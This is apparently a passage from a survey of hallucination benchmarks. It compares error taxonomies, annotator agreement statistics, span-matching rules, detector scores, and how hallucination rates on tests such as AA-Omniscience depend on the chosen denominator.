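FAVABench treats entity and relation errors as kinds of contradiction, but it uses the label "contradictory" only for whole sentences that are false. These make up 18.1% of its errors. Adding entity errors raises the share of contradictions to 66.4%, even before counting relation errors. A researcher who matched labels by name would therefore greatly underestimate how common contradictions are.

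FaithBench splits RAGTruth's baseless information category in two. Under RAGTruth, the shared prize and the memoir are both baseless, since the passage mentions neither. Under FaithBench, the prize is benign because it is real, while the memoir is an unwanted extrinsic hallucination because it doesn't exist.

One FAVABench label can also correspond to more than one RAGTruth label. If the passage had left out Curie's birth year, 1876 would still be an entity error in FAVABench, but its RAGTruth label would change from conflict to baseless information. The sentence and the facts would be the same in both cases, so no fixed table of equivalents could convert the FAVABench label into the RAGTruth one, and someone would have to check the passage.

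Published mappings can also disagree. Belikova and Rykov group RAGTruth's baseless information with FAVABench's invented type. Xu and colleagues list related terms from earlier work for each of HAD's types. They match baseless information to a type of unfaithfulness to the input and the invented type to a type of factual error, which are on different branches of their tree. Both choices are defensible. A claim about a memoir that doesn't exist is unsupported by the passage and also factually false, and each mapping relies on one of these facts.

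Belikova and Rykov's comparison wrongly lists FAVABench among the synthetic benchmarks, whose designers insert errors on purpose. Mishra and colleagues inserted errors only into the passages for training their detector, FAVA. The benchmark itself consists of annotated answers from ChatGPT and Llama 2. A quarter of the prompts came from a template, but the errors in the answers were the models' own. This difference matters when judging which errors are common. In the training data, each of the six types makes up roughly 15% of the errors because the researchers aimed for a balance. Among the natural errors in the benchmark, entity errors alone account for nearly half.

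### Four questions behind the labels

Labels fail to match largely because they record answers to four different questions, and a single statement can have an answer to each.

| Question | Labels that record an answer | Born in 1876 | Shared the 1903 prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the reference, and does it support the statement? | conflict and baseless information in RAGTruth, intrinsic and extrinsic in HalluLens, the two main branches of HAD | the passage and the historical record both contradict it | missing from the passage but true |
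| What form does the error take? | entity, relation and invented in FAVABench, most of HAD's eleven types | a wrong date | none, unless additions count as errors |
| How bad is it? | benign, questionable and unwanted in FaithBench, partly evident and subtle in RAGTruth | misleads the reader about a basic fact | harmless in most profiles, out of place in a strict summary |
| Where did it come from? | Types A, B and C in HALoGEN | misreading, faulty recall or a mistake in the training data | probably correct recall |

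Many schemes mix these questions in one list. In FAVABench, "entity" describes the form of an error, while "unverifiable" describes the result of a search for evidence. RAGTruth's four labels combine the error's relation to the passage with how easy the error is to spot or how serious it is. HAD defines a factual recall error as a single wrong fact that results from the model's failure to recall what it knows. This definition covers both the error's form and its origin, but annotators can't see the origin in the text.

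*Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022) already separated the question of whether an error is intrinsic or extrinsic from the question of whether it affects a noun phrase or a predicate. It converted the error types of four older datasets into a two-by-two grid that classifies every error on both questions. The conversion worked because most of the existing types implied both answers.

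Ravichander and colleagues similarly labelled each error in simplified texts by whether it inserted, substituted or deleted information, and separately by how severe it was. Insertions were severe in 93.8% of cases and substitutions in 91.8%. In this small sample, knowing the form of an error therefore helped little in predicting its severity.

Converting labels between taxonomies can lose the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic errors. *Identifying Factual Inconsistencies in Summaries* (2024) maps the intrinsic and extrinsic entity errors of an earlier dataset to a single entity label. A summary that confuses two people named in an article and one that introduces a person the article never mentions would both receive this label, although only the first can be fixed with a name from the article. The conversion also has a label for additions that covers "extrinsic-related" errors,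 but it is unclear from the description whether an added name would receive both labels.

### One merged taxonomy or separate labels

The best reason to merge the schemes is that researchers could then compare their results. Liu and colleagues, who proposed the unified definition of hallucination, ask what it means to report that a technique reduces hallucinations by 40% when the word has so many definitions. A shared list of types would make such figures clearer. Annotators would also need to make only one choice per error, and detectors would need to produce only one label.

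A partial merger can work for a limited purpose. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) puts FAVABench's entity, relation and contradictory errors in one class with HAD's recall and inference errors. This class has 224 positive answers from FAVABench and 120 from HADTest. The paper puts RAGTruth in a separate class and distinguishes only between answers with and without a marked span. These choices avoid the hardest boundaries between types, but they don't resolve the disagreement about the reference. An answer whose only addition was Curie's shared prize would be a negative example under the FAVABench rule and a positive one under the RAGTruth rule.

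Liu and colleagues also defend a unified framework against the objection that different tasks need different engineering solutions, arguing that a common structure explains why a solution works for one task and fails for another. For instance, supplying documents helps a model answer factual questions because the documents contain the facts, but it does little to help a model predict what a program will do, because that depends on the program's changing state. A shared structure also explains how a model can become more faithful in its summaries while becoming less accurate about the world.

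This is a good argument for making every benchmark state its reference and its rule for conflicting sources. It doesn't support a single list of error types, which Liu and colleagues don't propose. They in effect standardize the answer to the question about the reference, and their definition leaves researchers free to describe form, severity and origin as they like.

A merged list becomes too long to use if it keeps every distinction. Suppose a scheme distinguishes three relations to the reference, six forms, three degrees of severity and three origins. Separate labels require 15 options in total, but a single list would need up to 162 types (3 × 6 × 3 × 3). Some combinations are impossible, such as an opinion that the evidence refutes, but removing them would still leave far too many. In practice, designers keep some combinations and drop others, and the types that remain overlap.

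Cossio's survey is titled a comprehensive taxonomy, but it covers the basic distinctions, manifestations and causes of hallucination in separate chapters rather than in a single list. "Adversarial attacks" (prompts designed to make a model fail) still appear as both a manifestation and a cause. The manifestations can also overlap with one another. A false statement that a named lawyer had lost her licence could fit three of them: incorrect facts, defamation and legal inaccuracies.

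Lists of forms also tend to need new entries when researchers apply them to a new field. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), a study of how language models answer questions about documents in journalism, started from an existing scheme that classified each error by the kind of prompt that led to it, its category and its degree. Some errors fitted only under "miscellaneous", so the researchers developed new types specific to journalism. One author annotated all the answers, so another annotator might have fitted more of the errors into the existing categories. If form has its own label, researchers can add forms for their field without changing the other lists.

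Keeping the questions separate also has drawbacks. Each additional label takes time and gives annotators another chance to disagree. Annotators usually can't tell an error's origin from the text, and severity depends on the reader, so severity labels from one benchmark may not suit the users of another. The labels also aren't fully independent, because an invented book can never be a true addition.

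Separate labels seem better for building datasets, mainly because researchers can merge labels later but can't always split them. Suppose annotators record that the claim about the shared prize is true but that the passage doesn't support it. A researcher can then derive "no error" for FAVABench and baseless information with an "implicit_true" mark for RAGTruth, and can recognize a likely benign case for FaithBench. If the annotators had recorded only "baseless information", someone would have to check the fact again. A sensible minimum would be to label every statement for support and truth, and to add form when someone needs to correct the text. Researchers could leave severity and origin to studies that have the readers or training data to judge them.

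The list of questions could also include whether the model expressed uncertainty. Labels for this are needed to apply the definition in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, which counts a response as a hallucination only if it is both confident and incorrect. Only 35% of the recent papers it reviews define the term this way.

### Shared and unique distinctions

Nearly every detailed scheme distinguishes contradicting a reference from going beyond it. RAGTruth, ANAH, FaithBench and TRIVIA+ all have labels for this distinction. FAVABench separates errors contradicted by information on the web from statements that can't be confirmed there, and HAD makes the distinction twice, once for the input and once for world knowledge. The main exceptions are HalluLens, where "intrinsic" can cover both, and FActScore, where both count as "not supported".

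Several schemes also distinguish a wrong detail about a real thing from a thing that doesn't exist. FAVABench, HAD and *HalluTruthQA-4K* have labels for invented entities, while HalluLens tests for them with made-up names. Labels for opinions are less common. Among the six schemes in the Curie comparison, only FAVABench has a separate type for opinions, although TofuEval has a similar label for opinions stated as fact.

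Other distinctions belong to just one of the six schemes:

- FaithBench asks whether a reader would welcome an addition.
- RAGTruth separates evident from subtle errors and marks statements that result from empty data fields.
- HalluLens uses agreement with the training data to decide whether a statement is a hallucination in the first place.
- HALoGEN sorts errors by whether the training data contain the correct fact, an incorrect one or neither.
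- HAD has types for omitted information and for performing the wrong task.

Annotators can draw most of the widely shared distinctions by comparing an answer with a reference. Several of the unique distinctions require other information, such as the reader's preferences or the training data, which may be why other benchmarks haven't adopted them.

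## What finer labels cost in annotator agreement

Two annotators who compare the same answer with the same reference don't always choose the same label, and finer labels can make agreement harder. If annotators often disagree about a label, a model's score on that label depends partly on who labelled the answers.

### Splitting and merging in numbers

Suppose two annotators label the same 100 spans as supported, contradicted or unverifiable:

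| | Second annotator: supported | Second annotator: contradicted | Second annotator: unverifiable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: supported | 50 | 2 | 2 | 54 |
| First annotator: contradicted | 2 | 18 | 6 | 26 |
| First annotator: unverifiable | 2 | 6 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 54 | 26 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 spans. With these totals, they would agree on 39.9% by chance (0.54² + 0.26² + 0.20²), so Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is 0.67. Merging "contradicted" and "unverifiable" into a single label, "error", removes the 12 disagreements between them. Agreement rises to 92 spans, chance agreement to 50.3%, and kappa to 0.84.

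Both annotators saw an error in 42 of the spans, and they agreed on which of the two types it was in 30 of these. Chance would have produced about 21 matches, so the kappa for the choice of type alone is only 0.42. Neither of the earlier kappas measures this choice separately. The overall kappa is higher, at 0.67, mainly because the annotators are good at recognizing supported spans.

Splitting a label doesn't always lower kappa. Suppose that the totals stay the same, but the annotators now agree on 50 supported, 24 contradicted and 18 unverifiable spans. All 8 remaining disagreements involve "supported", so agreement is 92% with either two labels or three, but kappa is 0.87 with three labels and 0.84 with two. Splitting can never raise raw agreement, but it lowers the agreement expected by chance, so kappa rises if the annotators agree on the type of every error they both mark. If they chose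 different types for just 2 of the 42 spans they both marked as errors, the three-label kappa would fall to 0.83, below the two-label figure.

### Agreement at different levels of detail

Several research teams measured agreement at more than one level of detail on their own material:

| Benchmark | Coarser decision | Finer decision | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAVABench | 75.1% (any error in the sentence) | 60.3% (exact type, out of six) | unclear |
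| FaithBench | 0.679 (two classes) | 0.58 (three classes) | Krippendorff's alpha |
| HalluTruthQA | 0.92 (hallucinated or not) | 0.86 (5 broad types), 0.80 (22 narrow types) | Cohen's kappa |
| AgentHallu | 98.9 (hallucinated or not) | 81.9 (category), 77.9 (responsible step) | not named |

Agreement falls in every row as the labels get finer, but figures can be safely compared only within a row. The first pair of annotators in the example could report either 80% or 0.67 for the same labels, depending on the measure. The texts and the help that annotators received also differ between rows, so HalluTruthQA's 0.80 with 22 types and FaithBench's 0.58 with three classes don't show that 22 types are easier to apply than three.

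For FAVABench, Mishra and colleagues say they used Cohen's kappa but report percentages, so their figures could be kappa or raw agreement. A kappa of 0.751 for detection would be good, but raw agreement of 75.1% could be mediocre. If each annotator flagged three sentences in ten, chance alone would produce 58% agreement, and kappa would be about 0.41. Under either interpretation, agreement fell by about 15 points when annotators had to name the type of hallucination.

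Bao and colleagues measured agreement on FaithBench with Krippendorff's alpha, which starts from disagreement instead of agreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

As with kappa, an alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Unlike Cohen's kappa, alpha works with any number of annotators, even when some of them did not label every text. This matters for FaithBench, where every summary had two annotators and most had a third. For the first pair in the example, observed disagreement is 20% and expected disagreement is about 60%, so alpha is 0.67, the same as kappa. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommended at least 0.80 for firm conclusions and treated 0.667 as the lowest acceptable value for tentative ones.

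Krippendorff's alpha was 0.748 for the clear cases, which were labelled either consistent or unwanted. It fell to 0.679 when benign summaries were grouped with the consistent ones, and to 0.58 when "questionable" became a third class. Each step also seems to add summaries that are harder to judge, so the extra class isn't the only reason for the drop. Still, 0.58 is below Krippendorff's minimum, so model rankings that depend on the "questionable" label deserve little weight.

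Even these figures may overstate how well the annotators agreed. Bao and colleagues calculated alpha for whole summaries, using each annotator's worst label. If one annotator marked a wrong date as unwanted and another marked only a wrong name in the same summary as unwanted, they counted as agreeing, although they had found different errors. In the first round, when the annotators worked independently, alpha was sometimes as low as 0. Discussion then raised it considerably, and the published values were presumably calculated after it.

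Alansari and colleagues' HalluTruthQA figures are the most useful for judging how finer labels affect annotator agreement, because they use one statistic across a wide range of label sets. Kappa fell by only 0.12 between a yes-or-no label and 22 types, and half of that drop came from moving to five broad types.

Agreement was probably high because the questions have definite answers and experts had verified a reference answer for each. HalluScore's annotators also had verified answers, along with supporting evidence, and made only a yes-or-no decision, which helps explain their kappas of 0.94 to 0.98. Annotators may have confused HalluTruthQA's types more often than the overall kappa suggests. More than half of the answers contain no hallucination, and if those answers counted as another class, they would raise the kappa as the supported spans do in the example.

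In *AgentHallu*, Liu and colleagues report near-perfect agreement among annotators on whether an agent's run was hallucinated. This is unsurprising, because annotators only had to compare the agent's final answer with the known correct one. On general assistant tasks, they always agreed on whether a run was hallucinated, but agreed on which step caused the hallucination only 69.2% of the time.

Agreement was highest for tasks with long sequences of function calls, at 92.2 for the category and 85.4 for the step. Unclear labels therefore probably don't explain why leading models did so badly at finding the responsible step in tool-use errors. However, annotators saw explanations suggested by language models, which may have raised agreement, since two people who start from the same suggestion will agree more often.

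### Checking a label is not the same as choosing one

*HalluScope* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sorts errors in answers about images into 12 types. Some are perception errors, such as naming the wrong object or misreading a sign, and the rest are reasoning errors, such as faulty logic or wrong calculations. Gemini 3 Pro, a 2025 model, supplied the labels. If a smaller model had answered a question correctly, Gemini usually inserted errors into the answer. Otherwise, it marked the errors already there.

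Three annotators then judged whether the spans and types were correct in the same 100 answers. Individually, they accepted the labels for 80%, 80% and 76% of the answers, and at least two of the three accepted them for 86%. Jin and colleagues conclude that the labels are of high quality. The three pairs of annotators agreed on 76%, 74% and 66% of the answers.

Those percentages overstate how well the annotators agree, because two people who each accept about 80% of answers at random will agree on about two thirds of them. Corrected for chance, agreement (kappa) is about 0.25 for two of the pairs and almost exactly 0 for the third. The published figures also imply that all three annotators accepted the labels for only 54 of the 100 answers.

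Agreement would probably be higher on single spans, because an answer in the test set contains 4.6 marked spans on average, and one doubtful span could be enough for an annotator to reject the whole answer. Jin and colleagues attribute most disagreements to the type of error rather than to whether a span was wrong. They mention confusion between miscounting objects in the image and making a calculation error. If an answer gives seven apples where the picture shows six, the model may have miscounted the apples or added two groups incorrectly, and an annotator often can't tell which.

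This design can't show how often annotators would choose the same one of the 12 types without seeing Gemini's choice. They only judged whether that choice was acceptable, and several types may be acceptable for the same error.

### What merging does to a detector's score

Bai, Si and colleagues (2026), in *InFi-Check*, tested how much a detector's score depends on the fineness of the labels. They had language models write claims about news and encyclopedia articles and then insert errors of six types:

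- **Predicate:** the wrong action or relation.
- **Entity:** the wrong person or thing.
- **Circumstance:** a wrong detail such as a time or place.
- **Coreference:** a pronoun or merged sentence that points to the wrong thing.
- **Discourse link:** a reversed order of events or of cause and effect.
- **Extrinsic:** an addition that the article doesn't support.

Adding "no error" makes seven labels. Bai and colleagues then merged the first three error types into "semantic" and the next two into "discourse", which left four labels, and finally merged all the errors into one label. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for each label, on 519 test cases. InFi-Checker is Bai and colleagues' own detector, trained on data from the same procedure.

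| Model | Seven labels | Four labels | Two labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 81.8% | 90.0% |
| o3 | 60.8% | 74.1% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 59.2% | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| InFi-Checker (Qwen version) | 92.3% | 93.9% | 93.5% |

(The paper prints 94.98% for InFi-Checker with four labels, but its four class scores average 93.9%.)

Merging labels raises the scores partly because it makes guessing easier. Random guesses would be right 14% of the time with seven labels, 25% with four and 50% with two. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfection 100, GPT-4o rises from 59 with seven labels to 76 with four and 80 with two, so most of its improvement remains. InFi-Checker rises from 91 to 92, then falls to 87. This drop resembles that of the second pair of annotators in the example, who separated the error types so well that merging them lowered kappa.

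Merging labels helps only if it joins the ones that a detector confuses. GPT-4o labelled 12 of the 29 circumstance errors as predicate errors, but the four-label scheme does not count these as mistakes because it groups both types as "semantic". DeepSeek-V3.2 labelled 38 of the 64 coreference errors as entity errors. The two types are easy to confuse, since a pronoun that points to the wrong person also puts the wrong person into the sentence. The four-label scheme places them in different groups, so these mistakes still count until all errors share one label. GPT-4o also labelled 18 of the 30 discourse link errors as "no error", which merging error types cannot fix.

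These results concern models, not human annotators, and the right answers were unusually clear. A language model inserted each error with a particular type in mind, and GPT-4.1 filtered out doubtful cases. Three people checked 140 of the remaining cases and objected to only two.

Bai and colleagues also tested their detector on FRANK, an older dataset in which several people had labelled naturally occurring errors in news summaries with the same types. The detector's average accuracy over the seven labels was 38.7%, compared with 92.3% on their own benchmark. They had already excluded summaries in which most annotators saw a hallucination but no type had a majority. Some summaries contain several errors, which lowers the score of a detector that tends to name only one. With just two labels, the detector reached 80.8%. Differences in the texts may explain some of the drop, but an error's type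 can also be much less obvious to people who find an error than to someone who inserts one.

### Errors that annotators overlook

Two annotators may disagree because one of them missed an error, even if they interpret the labels the same way. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) studied what scientists notice when they read answers about their own research papers. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from 2023, generated the answers from retrieved passages.

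The researchers first developed a list of errors from 68 answers. Two scientists described the faults in the answers to their own questions, and a model developer described the faults in all 68. None of them had a fixed set of labels. Of their 49 distinct descriptions, 20 came from both the scientists and the developer, 15 only from the scientists, and 14 only from the developer. For one answer about testing a microphone array, the scientist noted a problem with the order of events, but the developer noted only missing detail. The researchers combined the descriptions into seven categories.

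Ten other scientists then each questioned the system about three of their own papers. They first commented freely on the answers, then reviewed them again using questions based on the list. The table shows how many of the ten noticed each error. The second column appears to count only people who had not mentioned the error before.

| Error | Unprompted | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterprets the paper | 10 | 0 |
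| Misses the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Leaves out references | 2 | 3 |
| Invents page, section, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Invents citation details | 1 | 8 |

The list made the largest difference for invented citation details, such as false author names and journal titles. Only one scientist noticed these unprompted, by chance, after seeing a mistake in their own name. The size of the effect is uncertain because the paper's table gives eight scientists for the second reading, but its text gives only five.

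Annotators always got the list on their second reading, and no comparison group reread the answers without it. Rereading alone might have revealed some of these errors. But it seems unlikely to have affected citation details so much more than everything else, so the list probably did draw attention to them.

If so, a detailed set of labels can give annotators more to disagree about, but it can also help them find errors. Two annotators who both check the citations are more likely to agree than two who check different things. The study didn't measure this, because each scientist read answers about different papers.

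A list can also narrow what people look for. In their free comments, the scientists described three kinds of hallucination missing from the list, including invented equations and false technical details. Martin-Boyle and colleagues found these only because the scientists first read without the list, which is a good reason to keep that order.

### Where an error begins and ends

Annotators who mark spans can agree that a statement is wrong, and on the type of error, but still mark different words. Suppose the sentence in the Gettysburg example reads "The battle was fought near Gettysburg and resulted in over 50,000 casualties." One annotator might mark "resulted in over 50,000 casualties" and another only "50,000". They have almost certainly found the same error, since one span contains the other, but a measure that requires identical spans would count this as a complete disagreement.

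Detectors face the same problem. The table shows how four rules score a detector when the annotator marked "resulted in over 50,000 casualties". The exact rule requires identical spans. Jin and colleagues use the next two rules, adapted from an earlier benchmark, MHALO. Their partial score is the harmonic mean of the share of the annotator's span that the detector marked and the share of the detector's span that lies inside the annotator's. Their overlap rule divides the number of words the two spans share by the number they cover together, and accepts a match if the result is at least 0.5. The last rule accepts a match if the spans share any text.

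| Detector marks | Exact | Partial | Overlap of at least half | Any contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| resulted in over 50,000 casualties | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| over 50,000 casualties | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| the whole sentence | 0 | 0.59 | 0 | 1 |
| 50,000 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 1 |

The exact rule gives no credit for "over 50,000 casualties", although an editor would find that span just as useful. Accepting any contact is too lenient, because a detector could get a perfect score by marking a single character in each error, without locating any error precisely enough for software to delete it. The two middle rules avoid these extremes, but they can rank the same predictions differently. For example, the partial score is higher for the whole sentence than for "50,000", while the overlap rule gives no credit for either.

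The choice of rule also affects comparisons between real detectors. Jin and colleagues tested several models on the 2,000 examples in MHALO. HalluScope-8B is their own detector, and HALODET-4B is their reconstruction of an earlier one.

| Model | Partial | Overlap of at least half |
|---|---|---|
| HalluScope-8B | 64.0 | 57.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 59.3 | 48.6 |
| GPT-5 | 52.1 | 40.2 |
| HALODET-4B | 45.3 | 39.2 |

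GPT-5 is 7 points ahead of HALODET-4B on the partial score but only 1 point ahead under the overlap rule. Moving from the partial score to the overlap rule lowers the two general models' scores by 11 or 12 points and the two specialized detectors' scores by about 6. The specialized detectors were trained on examples with marked spans, so they probably learned where annotators tend to start and end a span. Jin and colleagues also rewarded HalluScope-8B for overlap during training. Part of HalluScope-8B's lead under the overlap rule may therefore come from matching annotators' marking habits rather than from detecting errors better.

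Guidelines can reduce such differences, but even HalluTruthQA's rule of marking the shortest span that contains the whole error leaves room for interpretation. If an answer gives Marie Curie's birth year as 1876 instead of 1867, one annotator might mark "1876" and another only "76". Their spans match when compared by word but overlap by only half when compared by character.

Merged datasets, such as Huang and Lane's SHAM-Bench, combine the marking habits of different annotation teams. If one team marked single words and another marked long phrases, a detector that follows either habit will lose points on the other team's texts. Researchers can limit this by reporting results separately for each original dataset and by adding a sentence-level score, which depends less on the exact boundaries of the marked text.

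### What designers can do about disagreement

Discussion works best for correcting oversights, because an annotator who missed a wrong date will usually accept the error once somebody points it out. It is less suitable for differences of judgement, because the more confident or senior person may prevail without being right. Bao and colleagues tried to prevent this by encouraging annotators to keep their labels if they were sure of them. They also built a tool that highlights source sentences similar to a selected part of the summary, which makes annotators less likely to miss evidence.

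Once annotators have discussed their labels, though, their agreement no longer shows how consistently separate people apply them. In *AgentHallu*, Liu and colleagues reported the initial agreement before settling disputed cases, so a new team using the same labels can see how much disagreement to expect.

Researchers who merge labels after annotation should keep the detailed ones in the data. These may be useful for training a detector even if nobody trusts them enough to report a score for each, and even if the detector only has to give a yes-or-no verdict. Bai and colleagues trained a second version of their detector on the same examples but with only two labels, "hallucinated" and "no error". On six other yes-or-no benchmarks, it averaged 69.9, while the version trained on all the types averaged 83.7. The detailed version apparently also learned to cite evidence and to explain and correct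 errors, so the types may explain only part of the difference.

A hierarchy lets annotators choose a broad type when they can't decide on a narrow one. This helps only if the types that people confuse belong to the same broad group, and designers often group types by theory instead. In HalluScope, a wrong count is a perception error and a wrong calculation is a reasoning error, so the confusion that Jin and colleagues mention remains even at the broadest level. The coreference and entity errors in InFi-Check have the same problem. Designers could run a small trial in which several people label the same texts, then group the types that people mix up.

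Benchmarks can also keep every annotator's label instead of reducing them to one verdict. Mu-SHROOM, which Alansari and colleagues describe as a predecessor of their own competition, was a 2025 competition in which detectors had to locate hallucinated spans in 14 languages. Its organizers recorded what share of the annotators marked each part of an answer. They scored detectors on the parts that a majority had marked and on how well the detectors' confidence matched those shares. If every annotator marks "50,000" but only half mark the words around it, the shares preserve the difference between the clear error and its uncertain edges, which a majority vote would lose.

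This method is also an alternative to FaithBench's "questionable" label for debatable cases. Counting several people's answers measures disagreement more directly than asking each annotator to predict it. However, it requires paying more annotators, because two or three give only a rough estimate of how opinion divides.

Keeping all the labels also leaves open how to score a detector against them. On FRANK, Bai and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it matched any annotator's label. This is fair where several labels are reasonable, but it becomes more lenient with each different label an annotator adds, and it rewards a detector for repeating an annotator's mistake. A written reason for each label helps separate mistakes from real differences of opinion. FaithBench's annotators added such notes to the spans they marked, so readers can check whether a lone dissenter misread the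 source or noticed something the others missed.

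## What the figures say about a model's reliability

Two benchmarks can calculate very different hallucination percentages from the same annotator labels because they use different denominators. Most people who choose a model never see those labels. They see a single percentage, usually called the "hallucination rate", and take it as a measure of how far they can trust the model.

### One set of answers, three rates

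Suppose two models get the same 100 questions and may decline to answer any of them, which researchers call abstention.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 45 |
| Wrong | 35 | 5 |
| Declined | 5 | 50 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 35.0% | 5.0% |
| Wrong, as a share of attempts | 36.8% | 10.0% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 87.5% | 9.1% |

Any of the last three rows could appear on a leaderboard as a hallucination rate. A user who wants to know how often a model will give a wrong answer needs the share of all questions that it answers wrongly. A user deciding whether to believe an answer needs the share of attempted answers that are wrong. Wrong answers as a share of the questions not answered correctly measure how often a model makes up an answer instead of admitting that it lacks the right one.

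That last rate is easy to misread. A model with 95 right answers, 5 wrong ones and no refusals would have a rate of 100%, although it is far more accurate than either model in the table. But the rate has one advantage: it isn't affected by questions the model answers correctly. If the testers dropped 20 questions that Model A had answered correctly, its wrong answers would rise from 35% to 43.8% of all questions and from 36.8% to 46.7% of attempts, but they would still be 87.5% of the questions it did not answer correctly.

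### AA-Omniscience

The testing company Artificial Analysis calculates a model's hallucination rate as a share of the questions it did not answer correctly. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's test of factual knowledge, which launched with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. A software agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and trials on leading models helped ensure the questions were hard enough. Models get no documents or search engine, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident.

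Another language model then grades each response. One question asks for the heating value of a type of coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. The answer "28.0" is incorrect, "25" is partially correct because it is too imprecise, and an admission of uncertainty counts as not attempted. Two of the scores are

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partially correct + declined)

index = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

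The index runs from −100 to 100 and is zero when a model gives as many wrong answers as right ones. Model A would score 25 and Model B 40, so Model B would rank higher despite being less accurate. Only three of the 36 models in the original test scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A model that declined every question would score 0 and would have ranked fourth.

Two results from that test show how much the denominator matters. GPT-5 at high effort answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% correctly but had a hallucination rate of 26%, and Jackson and colleagues placed it among the more reliable models. These figures imply that GPT-5 was wrong on about 49% of all questions and Haiku on about 22%. Haiku declined to answer much more often, but when it did answer, it was about as likely to be wrong. Leaving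 out partially correct answers, 58% of its answers were wrong, compared with 56% of GPT-5's.

Reports about the test sometimes use the wrong denominator for the hallucination rate. One news item, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, defines hallucination as "incorrect answers divided by total answers", then gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. These can't both be shares of total answers, because they add up to more than 100%. The correct denominator is the 46% of questions that the model didn't answer correctly, and 88% of that is about 40% of all questions. Subtracting this from the 54% gives roughly the index of 13 that the item also reports.

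The leading models of autumn 2026 know much more but still differ greatly in how often they guess:

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | max | 59% | not given |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | max | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 4% | not given |

The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the rate for Opus 5.5 comes from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The other figures are on the company's results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

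Each model seems to have run at its highest effort setting, though not necessarily with the same amount of computation. The settings have different names, but "high" is the highest available for Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), and apparently for Carbon too. The Claude scores are also marked "default fallback". An earlier version of the page names Opus 4.8 as the fallback for Claude Fable 5, so a second model may have supplied some of the answers.

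All four rates come from a version of the test that Artificial Analysis introduced in October 2026. This version drops questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' indexes although the models had not changed. Comparing these indexes with those from 2025 would therefore understate progress.

A model with a rate of 59% can still answer most questions correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra, which had that rate, was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy. If it at least matched the 68% accuracy that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached at the start of November, it was wrong on no more than about 19% of the questions. For the two models with both a rate and an index, the formulas give the shares of right and wrong answers. Opus 5.5 was right on about 65% of questions and wrong on 17%, and Carbon was right on about 59% and wrong on 5%.

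A low hallucination rate does not show that a model knows much. In August 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. None of these figures predicts how often a model will be wrong in ordinary use, where many questions are easier and the model can often search the web.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary grading leads models to guess. If a model has no information about a person's birthday, a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. When a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Guessing can never lower the score, so developers who train or select models for high scores will end up with models that guess.

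A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs k points, a guess with probability p of being right earns on average

p − k × (1 − p)

If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses k points and declining scores zero, answering is better than declining only when the probability of being correct, p, is greater than k / (1 + k). With a penalty of one point, as in the AA-Omniscience index, a model should answer when its answer is more than 50% likely to be correct. The threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of three points and 90% with a penalty of nine. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the prompt so that a model can adjust to it. An instruction to answer only when "confident" does not specify a threshold.

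The penalty for a wrong answer can also decide which model ranks first. With a penalty of k points, Model A's total is 60 − 35k and Model B's is 45 − 5k, so A leads if the penalty is below half a point and B leads if it is higher. A may well be the better choice for somebody collecting ideas to check later. For drug doses, a penalty of nine points would give A a total of −255 and B a total of 0, which is no better than having no model.

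The argument shows that ordinary scoring gives developers a reason to tolerate guessing, but not how much of the guessing this incentive causes. Gemini 4 Argon's rate of 4% suggests that a developer can train a capable model to hold back from guessing even while many benchmarks still reward it.

Artificial Analysis includes both accuracy and hallucination in its overall Intelligence Index, whose fifth version has a maximum of 100 points. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience contributes 10% of the score and the "non-hallucination rate" 5%, according to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*. If the latter is 100% minus the hallucination rate, cutting GPT-6.2 Astra's rate from 59% to 4% would add almost three points, provided its accuracy stayed the same. But a model that declined every question would get all five points for non-hallucination, even though it would score zero on the AA-Omniscience index.

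### When models decline too often

A model that says it doesn't know misleads no one but leaves the user without an answer. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models do this. Its software picks random subjects from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and asks the model for an overview of about 200 words that must include three details. For the actor Robin Williams, these could be his occupation, birthplace and children.

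The software first looks for refusals. It then compares each remaining response with a description of the subject, to see whether the model is writing about the right thing at all, and checks the three details only if it is. Robertson and colleagues calculate the rate of wrong subjects from attempts alone. Their published figures for six of the 25 models, all from 2024 or 2025, also make it possible to work out the shares of all questions:

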